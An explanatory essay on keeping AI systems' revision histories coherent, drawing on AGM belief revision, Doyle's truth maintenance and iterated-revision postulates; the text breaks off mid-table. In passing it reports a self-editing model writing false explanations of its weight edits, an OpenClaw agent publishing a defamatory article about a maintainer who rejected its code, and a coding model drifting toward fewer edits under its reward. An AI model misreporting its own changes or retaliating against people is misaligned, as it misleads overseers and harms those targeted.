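# Coherent revision histories for AI systems that keep changing their goals or policies

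## What changes in an AI system that keeps learning

Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, whose weights are a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The developer then usually freezes the weights and releases the system. Continual learning is training that goes on after that point, task after task, without starting again. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the narrower problem from which the research field grew. A network trains on a sequence of tasks and should do well on all of them, even though the data from earlier tasks is no longer fully available. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where an update that improves performance on the newest task sharply degrades it on older ones. The field has since widened to include systems that also learn by changing memory, skills and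 rules stored outside the network.

A system that keeps changing passes through a series of versions, which can differ in what they treat as true, what they aim at and how they act. The sequence of those changes is the system's revision history. This history can be coherent, with each version keeping what it still has reason to keep and dropping what has lost its support. The changes can also leave the system with remnants of earlier versions that contradict each other.

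In a hypothetical case, a company runs a purchasing agent, an AI system that compares offers and orders machine parts with little supervision. In January the agent learns that a certain vendor is on the approved list. In February it learns that the vendor ships from overseas. In March the accounts department tells it that the approval was an error. In April its manager ranks delivery time above price, which used to come first. In June the company fine-tunes the agent's weights, which means training the network further on a small set of the agent's past orders. Some of those orders went to the vendor while it was still on the approved list.

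### Belief, goal and policy

A belief is something the system treats as true when it answers or acts. A goal is what the system's choices favour. Theorists represent a goal as a ranking of outcomes or as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that the system uses to choose an action in a given situation.

Older planning software kept the goal separate from the plan. Engineers wrote down the possible states of the world, the available actions with their effects, and the goal, and the program then searched for a plan. Anyone could find the program's goal by opening the file. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts this with agents built on language models, which work out a course of action while running, often from a goal stated incompletely in ordinary language. Foster divides an agent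 into a goal specification, a generator of policies, a memory and an interface to its environment, but only as a conceptual scheme, and does not claim that these are separate components of the machine. A written goal is also only an input to the agent. A purchasing agent's instructions may put delivery time first, but if its orders keep favouring the cheapest offer, its goal, in the sense used here, is still a low price.

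Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write a language model's behaviour as a policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the context. The context is all the text in front of the model when it responds, including instructions, stored notes and the conversation so far. Given $c$, the network computes a probability for each possible continuation. The formula has no separate term for beliefs or goals. Whatever the system believes and wants lies somewhere in the joint effect of $\theta$ and $c$, and the policy exists only as arithmetic over millions or billions of numbers.

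Reading a model's weights can reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let a small language model edit its own weights and kept the edits that raised its score on practice problems. One successful series of edits changed just 16 numbers, which control how quickly parts of the network's first layer discard what they have read. This raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 7.0% to 24.2%, but someone reading the 16 numbers would have found nothing recognisable as a belief about mathematics.

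Observers therefore have to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits several explanations. Suppose that in May the purchasing agent passes over the overseas vendor. It may be treating the vendor as unapproved, or as approved but too slow. An offer from the same vendor with next-day delivery from a local warehouse could help distinguish the two. Model editing methods, which rewrite particular facts in the weights, give researchers some direct access to what a network believes, but no method yields a full list of its beliefs.

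### Three places where change can happen

The agent's behaviour can change because someone edits its instructions and self-description, because its stored memory changes, or because its weights change. Instructions and memory both act through the context $c$, while a change to the weights $\theta$ alters how the network responds to every context. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides these sources of change more finely, into five layers.

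**Instructions and self-descriptions.** OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents on people's own machines or in private cloud containers, keeps an agent's instructions and self-description in plain text files. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, and SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw inserts the contents into the model's context on every turn, so an edit can take effect with the next response. Both the owner and the agent can edit the files. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a guide to running OpenClaw inside a sandbox, lists two ways to change them, one of which is to ask the agent to do it. OpenClaw's documentation includes a prompt that tells an agent to rewrite its SOUL.md. The manager's new ranking in April is a change of this kind, perhaps a single line long.

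Anyone with access to two versions of such a file can compare them word by word. The comparison shows how the instructions changed, but that isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. For example, OpenClaw by default cuts off any file longer than 20,000 characters, so a rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model.

**Stored memory.** The purchasing agent's first three lessons would normally go here. OpenClaw agents have a folder of daily notes and a file of longer-term memory, which NVIDIA describes as distilled from those notes. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that the agents can manage this memory themselves. An agent can use a new entry on its next task without any training. However, old and new experiences must share limited space in the context, and a larger store does not help if the agent retrieves the wrong entries.

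This kind of memory is also readable, with some limits. OpenClaw loads the long-term memory file only in private sessions, not in group conversations. If the correction about the vendor were only in that file, the agent would have it when talking to its manager but not in a shared channel, even though no one had changed anything. Stored routines can also go stale while remaining readable, and each reuse relies on a check made under earlier conditions, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research.

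**Weights.** Normally only the developer changes the weights, since this takes training equipment and access to the network's files. It is usually the slowest kind of change, and an update that helps with one task can harm others. It is also the hardest to interpret. An engineer can compare two sets of weights and see exactly which numbers differ, but learns almost nothing about what the difference means without running both versions and comparing their behavior. When the company fine-tunes its purchasing agent in June, nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether the training has strengthened a preference for the overseas vendor.

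### What changes in deployed systems today

In systems now in use, instructions and memory change routinely, but weights mostly stay the same between tasks. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents as largely static, with fixed parameters, and treats external memory as a way for them to improve anyway.

A practical reason for this division is that an operator seems to get most of the benefit of learning without changing the weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a model with 9 billion weights 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. With nothing carried over, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Keeping records of earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and training the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. The experiment used one small model and at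 most 44 tasks per environment, so weight training might help more over a longer run.

The case of "MJ Rathbun" shows that changes to a self-description can matter outside the laboratory. This OpenClaw agent published a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib library, after he rejected its code. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February 2026 and had been rotating it between several AI models. In a later study, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the experimenters did not let any of the thirteen agents write to its own SOUL.md, because they wanted to prevent the personality drift seen in the Rathbun case. Drift here means a cumulative change in goals or behaviour that nobody decided on as a whole.

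Developers replace the weights of deployed products when they release new versions, and at least one does so very often. Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated March 2026 by the online course Daily Dose of Data Science), describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and puts the new version into service. This is continual learning in a commercial product, though Cursor's training system makes the changes and Cursor tests each version before releasing it.

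Self-modification occurs when a system changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights. Systems ordinarily change their own instructions and memory, as OpenClaw shows. The evidence that they can change their own weights comes from research, most of it very recent. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and its graded answers to practice problems, but blocked all the usual training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) had found no independent replication by late November.

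Each of Fan's sessions also started from the original weights, so the experiment produced separate edits rather than a series in which each version makes the next. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) comes closer to a revision history because each edited model wrote the next edit. Over five generations, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Both experiments measured edits by the share of correct answers, so the results don't show what happened to anything resembling a goal.

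### The history and the record

A record is what the system, its developer or both have written down about the revision history. The record can differ from the actual history in several ways.

A change can happen without anyone noting where it came from. The operator of MJ Rathbun later said he could not tell which model had introduced or altered some lines in the agent's configuration. Records can also disappear during normal operation. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, notes that once initialisation is over, the agent deletes the set-up file that helped to define it. For text, saving dated versions of each file prevents much of this loss, and OpenClaw's documentation recommends keeping the self-description versioned. It also advises against turning SOUL.md into a changelog, so the account of changes has to be kept elsewhere.

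Worse, a record can be false. The model in Ling and colleagues' experiment had to attach an explanation to each edit of its weights. One of its largest gains came from an edit that raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 11.8% to 61.0%. The model described this edit as undoing a mistaken multiplication by about −1.98, but the edit multiplied the weights by that number. Another explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11.", a sentence copied from an answer to a practice problem. Both edits improved the practice score, but someone who had only the explanations would have learned nothing true about either. The model was very small, with 0.8 billion weights, and a larger one may explain its edits better. Its explanations would still have to be checked against the edits, because they could be plausible and wrong.

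An exact archive is not enough for a coherent revision history either. Cursor could save every version of Composer's weights and still have no statement of what the model had come to favour. By contrast, if the purchasing agent overwrites "approved" with "not approved" in March, its memory is correct and easy to read, but an auditor can't use it to find out why the agent ordered from that vendor in February.

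### Three questions

A system that keeps learning needs rules that keep its series of changes coherent. In March the purchasing agent should give up the approval and whatever it had concluded from the approval alone, but it has no reason to forget that the vendor ships from overseas. Logicians have worked out rules for revising beliefs, and there are separate theories of changing preferences and of agents that modify themselves. None of them covers a system that does all three at once in a network whose beliefs nobody can list. Goals raise a further difficulty, because Foster asks whether an observation may change a goal or only beliefs about how to achieve it. The manager is allowed to make delivery time the top priority, but a vendor that delivers quickly presumably isn't allowed to do so by e-mail, even though the agent receives both messages as text.

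Keeping an accurate record of changes to an AI system's files looks like ordinary bookkeeping, provided that someone does it. When the changes are to the system's weights, it is unclear what an accurate record would contain beyond the numbers themselves, and the system's own account of those changes may be worthless.

Composer, a coding assistant in use, offers a small example of how a failure would show. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which is often the right thing for a coding assistant to do, and its rate of editing began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed because they were monitoring that rate, and they changed the reward. The purchasing company would need to track a comparable figure, such as the share of orders going to vendors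 whose approval has lapsed, and to have started before June.

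## What makes a series of revisions coherent

Logicians have studied belief change as a subject of its own since the 1980s. Most of their work builds on the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The model represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, $K$, which contains every sentence the agent holds and everything that follows logically from those sentences. Such a set is infinite, so no machine could store it, but it makes the rules easier to state. An agent can change $K$ in three ways. Expansion, $K+p$, adds a sentence $p$ with its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ without adding its negation. Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever conflicts with it.

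The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), last revised in July 2026, builds revision out of the other two operations, where $\neg p$ means "not $p$":

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

When the accounts department tells the purchasing agent in March that the vendor's approval was an error, the agent first stops believing that the vendor is approved, then adds the belief that the vendor is not approved. There are usually several ways to carry out the first step. AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational way of revising should meet, but it does not choose one way. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, found three separate ideas of coherence in these postulates.

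### Three kinds of coherence

What Rott calls synchronic coherence requires an agent's beliefs to fit together at each moment. In AGM terms, the belief set after a revision must contain all its logical consequences, and it must be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself.

Coherence across time, or diachronic coherence, concerns the step from one belief set to the next. The agent should change no more than the input requires. AGM has two postulates of this kind. If the input $p$ is compatible with the current belief set $K$, revising by $p$ should add only what follows from $K$ and $p$ together, and it should remove nothing.

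Coherence across possible inputs, or dispositional coherence, concerns how the agent would respond to different messages if they arrived at the same moment. AGM compares revision by $p$ with revision by the stronger sentence $p \wedge q$ ("$p$ and $q$"). If the agent would still regard $q$ as possible after accepting $p$, then

$$K*(p \wedge q) = (K*p)+q$$

Learning $p$ and $q$ together should lead to the same beliefs as learning $p$ and then simply adding $q$. Logicians have proved that an agent meets this condition exactly when some well-behaved preference ordering could explain its choices about which beliefs to give up.

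An agent can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. Suppose the purchasing agent adds notes but never deletes any. In March it writes "vendor not approved" below "vendor approved". It has made the smallest change it could, but its beliefs now contradict each other.

Incoherence is harder to spot when it lies between an agent's responses to different possible inputs. Suppose the agent believes that vendors A, B and C all hold valid safety certificates. If it heard that at least one of the three had lapsed, it would conclude that B's had lapsed and keep its beliefs about A and C. If it heard instead that at least one of B's and C's had lapsed, it would conclude that C's had lapsed and keep its beliefs about A and B. Each response leaves the agent's beliefs consistent and gives up only one of them, the fewest possible. But the two responses are incoherent together. The second message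 rules out only one possibility that the first allowed, which is that A's certificate alone has lapsed, and the agent's response to the first message already rejects that possibility. The agent therefore has no reason to conclude that C's certificate has lapsed instead of B's.

Rott and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both describe a rule that fails in the opposite way. Whenever a new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, the agent keeps the new sentence and its consequences and forgets everything else. In March the purchasing agent would believe only that the vendor is not approved, and would have forgotten that the vendor ships from overseas. Its beliefs are consistent and its responses to different inputs fit together, because the rule satisfies every AGM postulate. The AGM postulates about change over time apply only when the input is compatible with what the agent already believes,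 so they don't limit what it may discard in a conflict. Rott therefore calls it a "pure myth" that existing theories of belief revision rest on minimal change.

Logicians have since proposed extra postulates to protect unrelated beliefs. These postulates divide the belief set into parts that share no elementary sentence and let an input change only the parts it is relevant to. The encyclopedia reports that they are compatible with AGM, so a designer who wants coherence across time can add them, but AGM alone does not guarantee it.

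### A rule that is part of what it revises

In AGM, a revision is a function that takes an old belief state and a new sentence and returns a new belief state. Rott asks where this function belongs. When two beliefs conflict, no objective criterion settles which one to give up, so the choice depends on which the agent values more. The rule for revising beliefs is therefore part of the agent's state of mind. But the rule is also supposed to revise that state of mind, so the function would have to operate on a state that includes the function itself.

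One way to avoid the circularity is to split the state into a pair, $\langle K, * \rangle$, and let the rule $*$ revise only the beliefs $K$, so that the rule stays the same through any number of revisions. Rott objects that such an agent is insensitive to its own history. If a long series of corrections happened to return it to its initial beliefs, it would respond to the next message exactly as it would have at the start. The order in which it learned two things also could not affect its later responses if either order left it with the same beliefs. Some agents may give most weight to what they learned long ago, and others to what they learned most recently. Rott recommends neither, but wants a theory that can describe both.

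He proposes to represent the whole belief state as one function that takes sequences of inputs. For any finite sequence, the function returns the beliefs the agent would have after receiving those inputs in that order. The agent's current beliefs are the value for the empty sequence. If the agent now receives a sequence $\Phi$, its new state is the function $*'$ defined by

$$*'(\Psi) = *(\Phi \cdot \Psi)$$

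where $\Phi \cdot \Psi$ is $\Phi$ followed by any further sequence $\Psi$. In January, for example, the purchasing agent's state already settles what it would believe after hearing that the vendor ships from overseas and then that the approval was an error. Nobody has to supply a second rule for revising the first one.

This solves the circularity by building all of the agent's later development into its initial state, so coherence across time becomes a condition on that state. A language model with frozen weights roughly fits this description if the messages in its context are the sequence of inputs, although it returns probabilities for text rather than a belief set. Fine-tuning fits less well because the company's June training replaces the function that turns contexts into responses. Rott's scheme could cover it only by counting the training examples as inputs and the training procedure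 as part of the function. Rott also leaves out what he calls "revolutionary" cases, in which an agent's concepts shift, and says that no logical theory of belief change yet covers them.

### What a record has to do

All three kinds of coherence are properties of the revision history, so they hold or fail whether or not anyone records it. A record of that history must be true and contain enough to explain a change or reverse it.

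A series of revisions can be coherent even if the record of it is false. Suppose that in March the purchasing agent gives up its belief in the approval and whatever depended on it, and keeps everything else. Its log says the correction came from the manager, but the accounts department sent it. The agent revised its beliefs well, but an auditor who relied on the log would question the wrong person.

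An accurate record can also describe an incoherent history. Another agent might switch the same vendor between approved and unapproved every Monday, without any new information, and log each switch with its date and the previous value. The log would be accurate, and anyone could use it to restore an earlier setting, but the agent would have had no reason to make the changes.

An accurate record can still leave out too much to be useful. The entry "vendor status changed, 3 March" neither explains the change nor helps anyone undo it. Someone would need a saved copy of the old file to undo the change and a note of the reason to explain it.

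AGM gives little guidance on any of this. According to the encyclopedia, the model has no explicit representation of time, and its language cannot express an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. A belief set therefore does not record how it came about. This matters for the change in March, when the accounts department said that the approval had been an error. It might instead have said that a genuine approval had expired on 1 March. Logicians call the first kind of change a revision, because the agent learns something new about an unchanged world, and the second an update, because the world itself has changed. Either way, the agent ends up believing that the vendor is not approved, but the February orders were in order only if the approval had been genuine. One remedy is to attach a time to every sentence, so that the agent stores "approved in February" and "not approved in March" as separate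 beliefs that can both be true.

### Why a record must keep reasons

A record of everything an agent believes at each date would not show which beliefs it holds in their own right and which it derives from others. The encyclopedia gives the example of Abe and Bob. Let $p$ mean that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry, and let $q$ mean that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe believes $p$ and $q$, each in its own right. Bob believes $p$ and $p \leftrightarrow q$, which means that Ms. Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it. Each man's beliefs logically imply the other's, so the two have the same belief set.

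Abe and Bob then learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe replaces $p$ with $\neg p$ and keeps $q$, so he still expects Ms. Smith to vote in favour. Bob replaces $p$ with $\neg p$ and keeps $p \leftrightarrow q$, so he concludes that she will not. The two men held the same beliefs beforehand, so nobody could have predicted or explained the difference from a complete list of those beliefs.

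Abe and Bob differ in their belief bases. A belief base contains only the beliefs an agent holds in their own right, and the rest of the belief set follows from it. When a derived belief loses its support in the base, the agent gives it up too. Defenders of belief sets can instead say that Abe and Bob have the same belief set but different priorities about what to keep. Either way, the record has to contain something beyond the beliefs themselves.

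A second argument comes from the most disputed AGM postulate, Recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

If an agent gives up $p$ and then adds $p$ again, Recovery requires all of its original beliefs to return. Some ordinary cases support this. Someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to be back where she started. Recovery also looks attractive to anyone who wants changes to be reversible, because it appears to guarantee that adding a belief back undoes its removal.

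The encyclopedia adapts a counterexample to Recovery from the philosopher Isaac Levi. An agent believes that a coin was tossed ($c$) and that it landed heads ($h$). It wants to consider whether the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so it removes $c$ and then adds it back. A coin cannot land heads without a toss, so the agent must also give up $h$ when it removes $c$. But under Recovery, $h$ returns as soon as the agent adds $c$ again. This can happen only if the agent kept the sentence "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads" after giving up $c$, even though it had believed that sentence only because it follows from $h$.

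A belief base avoids this problem. The base contains $c$, $h$ and some unrelated background beliefs. Removing $c$ also requires removing $h$, which leaves only the background beliefs. Adding $c$ back restores the belief that there was a toss, but not any belief about its result.

The same thing happens when new evidence restores the belief. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. When she gives up the belief that he is a criminal, she also gives up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later she learns that George is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal. According to Recovery, she must then believe again that he is a mass murderer. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, reports numerous counterexamples to the postulate and no widely accepted weaker replacement.

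A revision record should distinguish learning something again from cancelling its removal. Suppose a vendor's approval in January came with a credit limit of €20,000, and the purchasing agent dropped both in March after a message from the accounts department. If the department writes in July that its March message was a mistake, the agent should restore the approval and the credit limit. If it writes instead that the vendor has passed a new audit, the agent should restore only the approval, because nobody has set a new limit. The approval returns in both cases, so the agent can respond correctly only if it has kept the reasons for the earlier changes.

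### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979, six years before AGM, the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program that records reasons. He called it a truth maintenance system, and later a reason maintenance system. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes a simplified version. Its nodes can stand for beliefs, desires, rules or anything else the larger program reasons about. Each node is labelled "in" if the program currently accepts it and "out" if not. A sentence and its negation can both be out, so "out" doesn't mean false.

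A reason, also called a justification, has three parts: a list of nodes that must be in, a list of nodes that must be out, and the node that the reason supports. If both lists are empty, the supported node is a premise. For the purchasing agent, the reasons in February could look like this:

| Must be in | Must be out | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (nothing) | The January list names the vendor, with a limit of €20,000 |
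| (nothing) | (nothing) | The vendor ships from overseas |
| The January list names the vendor | Accounts reported an error | The vendor is approved |
| The January list names the vendor | Accounts reported an error | The credit limit is €20,000 |
| The vendor is approved | (nothing) | The agent may order from the vendor |

In February nobody has reported an error, so that node is out and the other five are in. In March the message from accounts arrives, and the system relabels the nodes:

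1. The agent adds "accounts reported an error" as a premise, and the node comes in.
2. The two reasons that required this node to be out stop applying. "The vendor is approved" and "the credit limit is €20,000" have no other support, so they go out.
3. "The agent may order from the vendor" depended on the approval, so it goes out too. If the manager had separately authorised orders, that second reason would have kept it in.
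4. "The vendor ships from overseas" depends on none of this and stays in.

The agent still stores the reasons. If the accounts department withdraws its error report in July, the agent removes that premise, which brings back the approval, the credit limit and the permission to order. If the vendor passes a new audit instead, the agent adds a new reason for the approval, which brings back the approval and the permission to order but leaves the old credit limit out. The system therefore handles both July messages correctly, which Recovery could not.

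Every node labelled "in" must also have a noncircular argument from premises or assumptions. Suppose the agent believes the vendor is reliable because it is a regular supplier, and believes it is a regular supplier because it is reliable. Once the other evidence for both beliefs is gone, neither can stay "in", because each is supported only by the other.

The same reasons can allow more than one set of labels. If one reason makes vendor X the default as long as Y is not, and another makes Y the default as long as X is not, then either vendor can be the default. Doyle designed the program to choose the labels closest to the current ones, but it only approximates this because the exact calculation is slow. Two agents with identical reasons can therefore end up with different defaults if they started with different labels, so a complete record must include the labels as well as the reasons.

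Doyle's truth maintenance system can resolve some contradictions but leaves others in place. Almeida and Casals present truth maintenance as a way of keeping a knowledge base consistent, a mistake that Doyle says many discussions make. His system imposes no logic on its nodes and does not interpret them, so the surrounding program has to mark which nodes represent contradictions. When a marked node becomes believed, a separate procedure traces the argument for it back to assumptions, which are beliefs that hold only as long as some other node is not believed. The procedure then defeats one of those assumptions. If the argument rests entirely on premises, the contradiction stays.

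The philosopher Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors argued against keeping reasons, partly because experiments show that people rarely remember why they believe something. Gärdenfors added that tracking reasons takes too much computation, and that an agent can sometimes reconstruct them from its entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Doyle replies that any ordering detailed enough to yield the reasons would take at least as much computation to update as the reasons themselves. The point about human memory matters little for a system that can store its reasons in a file. The computational objection is more serious, but it also applies to AGM. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is infeasible for large applications because it takes too much computation in the worst case.

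An AI system built on a language model could apply this method to its notes and instructions by storing a reason beside each entry, but not to its weights, which have no nodes to label. A written explanation is also weaker than one of Doyle's reasons. In Doyle's system, the reasons determine the labels, so a mistaken reason changes what the program accepts, and someone may notice. By contrast, the false explanations that Ling and colleagues' model attached to its weight edits had no effect on what the edits did.

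### How much of the history a revision rule remembers

A revision operator is a rule for revising beliefs that an agent can apply repeatedly. Almeida and Casals report that Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson classify these operators by how much of its own history each operator retains.

Operators without memory treat a belief set the same way however the agent arrived at it. The standard example is full meet revision, which forgets all earlier beliefs when new information conflicts with them. Operators with full memory keep the whole history of changes, which a rollback requires. Most proposed operators fall in between. They store some information about how the agent reached its current beliefs and use it in later revisions, but not enough for a rollback.

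A small example shows why partial memory isn't enough. Many of these operators store a plausibility ranking, which orders possible situations from most to least plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in the top situation. Suppose there are three situations and the agent learns something that is true only in situation 3. One simple operator moves situation 3 to the top and leaves the others in their old order, so the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 both become 3, 1, 2. The new ranking keeps some information about the old one, since situation 1 still ranks above situation 2. But nobody can tell from it which ranking the agent started with, even knowing exactly what the agent learned.

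Some operators, such as radical revision, lose more than this by excluding every situation in which a new belief is false, which makes the belief permanent. An agent that used radical revision in January to accept the vendor's approval would have no situation left that fits the March correction. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates, a set of conditions on repeated revision, constrain how a ranking may change but do not require the agent to keep the old ranking.

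Rott's functions depend on history but don't record it. After a sequence of inputs $\Phi$, the agent's state is the new function $*'$, and different starting states with different inputs can lead to the same $*'$. To return to an earlier state, an agent must have stored the original function and the inputs separately. With both, it can drop the last input, or remove one from the middle and reapply the rest. Fine-tuned weights are similar. The purchasing agent's weights in July depend on its weights in May, but the company can restore the May version only if it saved a copy.

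### Minimal change and the status quo

To be coherent across time, an agent must change as little as possible. Critics can object that this favours whatever the agent believed first, which makes bad early beliefs harder to correct.

The usual defence, as Doyle summarises it, is that acquiring information takes resources, so an agent should not lose it unnecessarily. An agent that forgets where a vendor ships from, for example, will have to find out again. This is a good argument for keeping sound information, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether its information is sound. According to the encyclopedia, belief revision theory focuses on consistency rather than truth. Learning theory, which studies how an inquirer can arrive at true beliefs, often relies on operations that violate the AGM postulates.

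Often there is also no smallest change to make. If an agent believes two unrelated things and learns that they are not both true, it can give up either one, and neither choice preserves more than the other. Trying to keep as many beliefs as possible also has strange results. Before March, the purchasing agent believes that the vendor is approved, so its belief set also contains "the vendor is approved or its warehouse has a red door" and "the vendor is approved or its warehouse has no red door". Together these imply that the vendor is approved, so the agent must drop at least one of them to give up the approval. If it wants to lose as little as possible, it keeps the other. When it then adds that the vendor is not approved, it has to conclude either that the warehouse has a red door or that it doesn't, even though it has never considered the question. The same reasoning applies to every other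 question, so the agent ends up with an opinion on everything.

For this reason AGM allows an agent to give up more than the bare minimum. In another respect AGM is biased against the status quo, because its Success postulate requires the agent to accept every new input. A purchasing agent that followed it would believe any vendor that e-mailed to say it was on the approved list. Logicians have developed alternatives in which the agent can refuse an input. In Makinson's screened revision (1997), for instance, the agent rejects any input that conflicts with a set of core beliefs. If the list of approved vendors is part of the core, the vendor's e-mail has no effect. But the correction from the accounts department has no effect either, because the rule depends on what a message claims and not on who sent it.

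Strict conservatism has problems even by its own standard. Rott looked for a rule that would preserve as much as possible of both an agent's beliefs and its dispositions to revise them. He found that the rule shared a "decisive weakness" with an earlier proposal by Craig Boutilier, and he traced this weakness to how such rules handle evidence that arrives over time. Small changes can also accumulate, so a hundred revisions that each change as little as possible can still leave almost none of the original beliefs in place.

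The objection therefore succeeds against minimal change as an aim in itself. It is much weaker against the rule in Doyle's system, which keeps a belief if and only if at least one of its reasons still holds, regardless of how long the agent has held the belief. The system favors the current state only when the reasons allow more than one outcome, as with the two default vendors. The agent then stays with its current vendor, but this preference doesn't override any reason to switch.

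## Rules for revising beliefs again and again

The purchasing agent revises its beliefs in January, February and March, so it needs a rule that it can apply each time to the beliefs left by the previous revision. The AGM postulates govern one revision at a time. Later logicians added rules for a series of revisions, but they still disagree about which ones to include.

### What AGM requires of one revision

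AGM has eight postulates for revision. In the table, $\mathrm{Cn}(X)$ stands for everything that follows logically from $X$.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = \mathrm{Cn}(K*p)$ | The new belief set contains all its consequences |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The agent accepts the input |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | The agent adds only what its old beliefs and the input imply together |
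| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If the input conflicts with nothing, the agent removes nothing |
| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | A consistent input never leads to contradictory beliefs |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K*p = K*q$ | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | $K*(p \wedge q) \subseteq (K*p)+q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together yields nothing beyond learning $p$ and then adding $q$ |
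| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K*p$, then $(K*p)+q \subseteq K*(p \wedge q)$ | If $q$ is still possible after learning $p$, learning both together also yields nothing less |

In 1988 Adam Grove represented these postulates geometrically. Each point on a sheet of paper is a possible world, one complete way things could be. The worlds in which all the agent's beliefs are true form a circle in the middle. Larger circles surround it, and worlds further out are less plausible. To revise by $p$, the agent finds the smallest circle containing at least one world where $p$ is true. It then believes whatever holds in all the worlds in that circle where $p$ is true. If $p$ is compatible with its current beliefs, this is the middle circle; otherwise it is a larger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grove proved that the rules of this form are exactly the ones that satisfy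 the AGM postulates.

The circles contain the same information as a plausibility ranking of situations. Here $x \le y$ means that situation $x$ is at least as plausible as situation $y$, and $[p]$ is the set of situations in which $p$ is true. After revising by $p$, the agent believes exactly what is true in all of the most plausible situations in $[p]$, written $\min([p], \le)$.

### Why the second revision is left open

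The agent needs a full set of circles to carry out a revision. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, point out that the AGM postulates fix only the new middle circle, which holds the most plausible situations, and leave the rest of the ranking unrestricted.

The purchasing agent example shows how much AGM leaves open. The vendor is either approved or unapproved, and it ships either from overseas or domestically, which gives four situations, AO, AD, UO and UD. By the end of February the agent believes that the vendor is approved and overseas, so AO alone is at the top of its ranking. The other three can follow in any order, with or without ties, which gives 13 possible rankings. When the accounts department withdraws the approval in March, only UO and UD remain, and AGM allows three outcomes. The agent still believes the vendor is overseas if UO ranks higher, decides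 that it is domestic if UD ranks higher, and has no opinion if they are tied.

*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2014) gives a more everyday example. Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that it will be sunny on Wednesday, and that forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days, so she gives up her belief about Wednesday. Tuesday turns out to be sunny, so she has to give up either her belief that she heard the forecast correctly or her belief that forecasts are always reliable. Her original ordering of beliefs determined Monday's revision, but AGM does not provide a new ordering for Tuesday's.

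### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that AGM is too weak to protect an agent's conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what it would conclude if it learned something else. One example is "If the approval fell through, the vendor would still be overseas." In their framework, a revision takes a belief state $E$, which includes the ranking, and returns another. $B(E)$ is the set of beliefs the agent holds in $E$.

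They added four postulates, each equivalent to a condition on the ranking. In the table, $\le$ is the ranking before a revision by $p$ and $\le'$ is the ranking after it. The symbols $<$ and $<'$ mean "strictly more plausible".

| | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If $q$ implies $p$, then $B((E*p)*q) = B(E*q)$ | Where $p$ is true in both $x$ and $y$: $x \le' y$ exactly when $x \le y$ |
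| DP2 | If $q$ implies $\neg p$, then $B((E*p)*q) = B(E*q)$ | Where $p$ is false in both $x$ and $y$: $x \le' y$ exactly when $x \le y$ |
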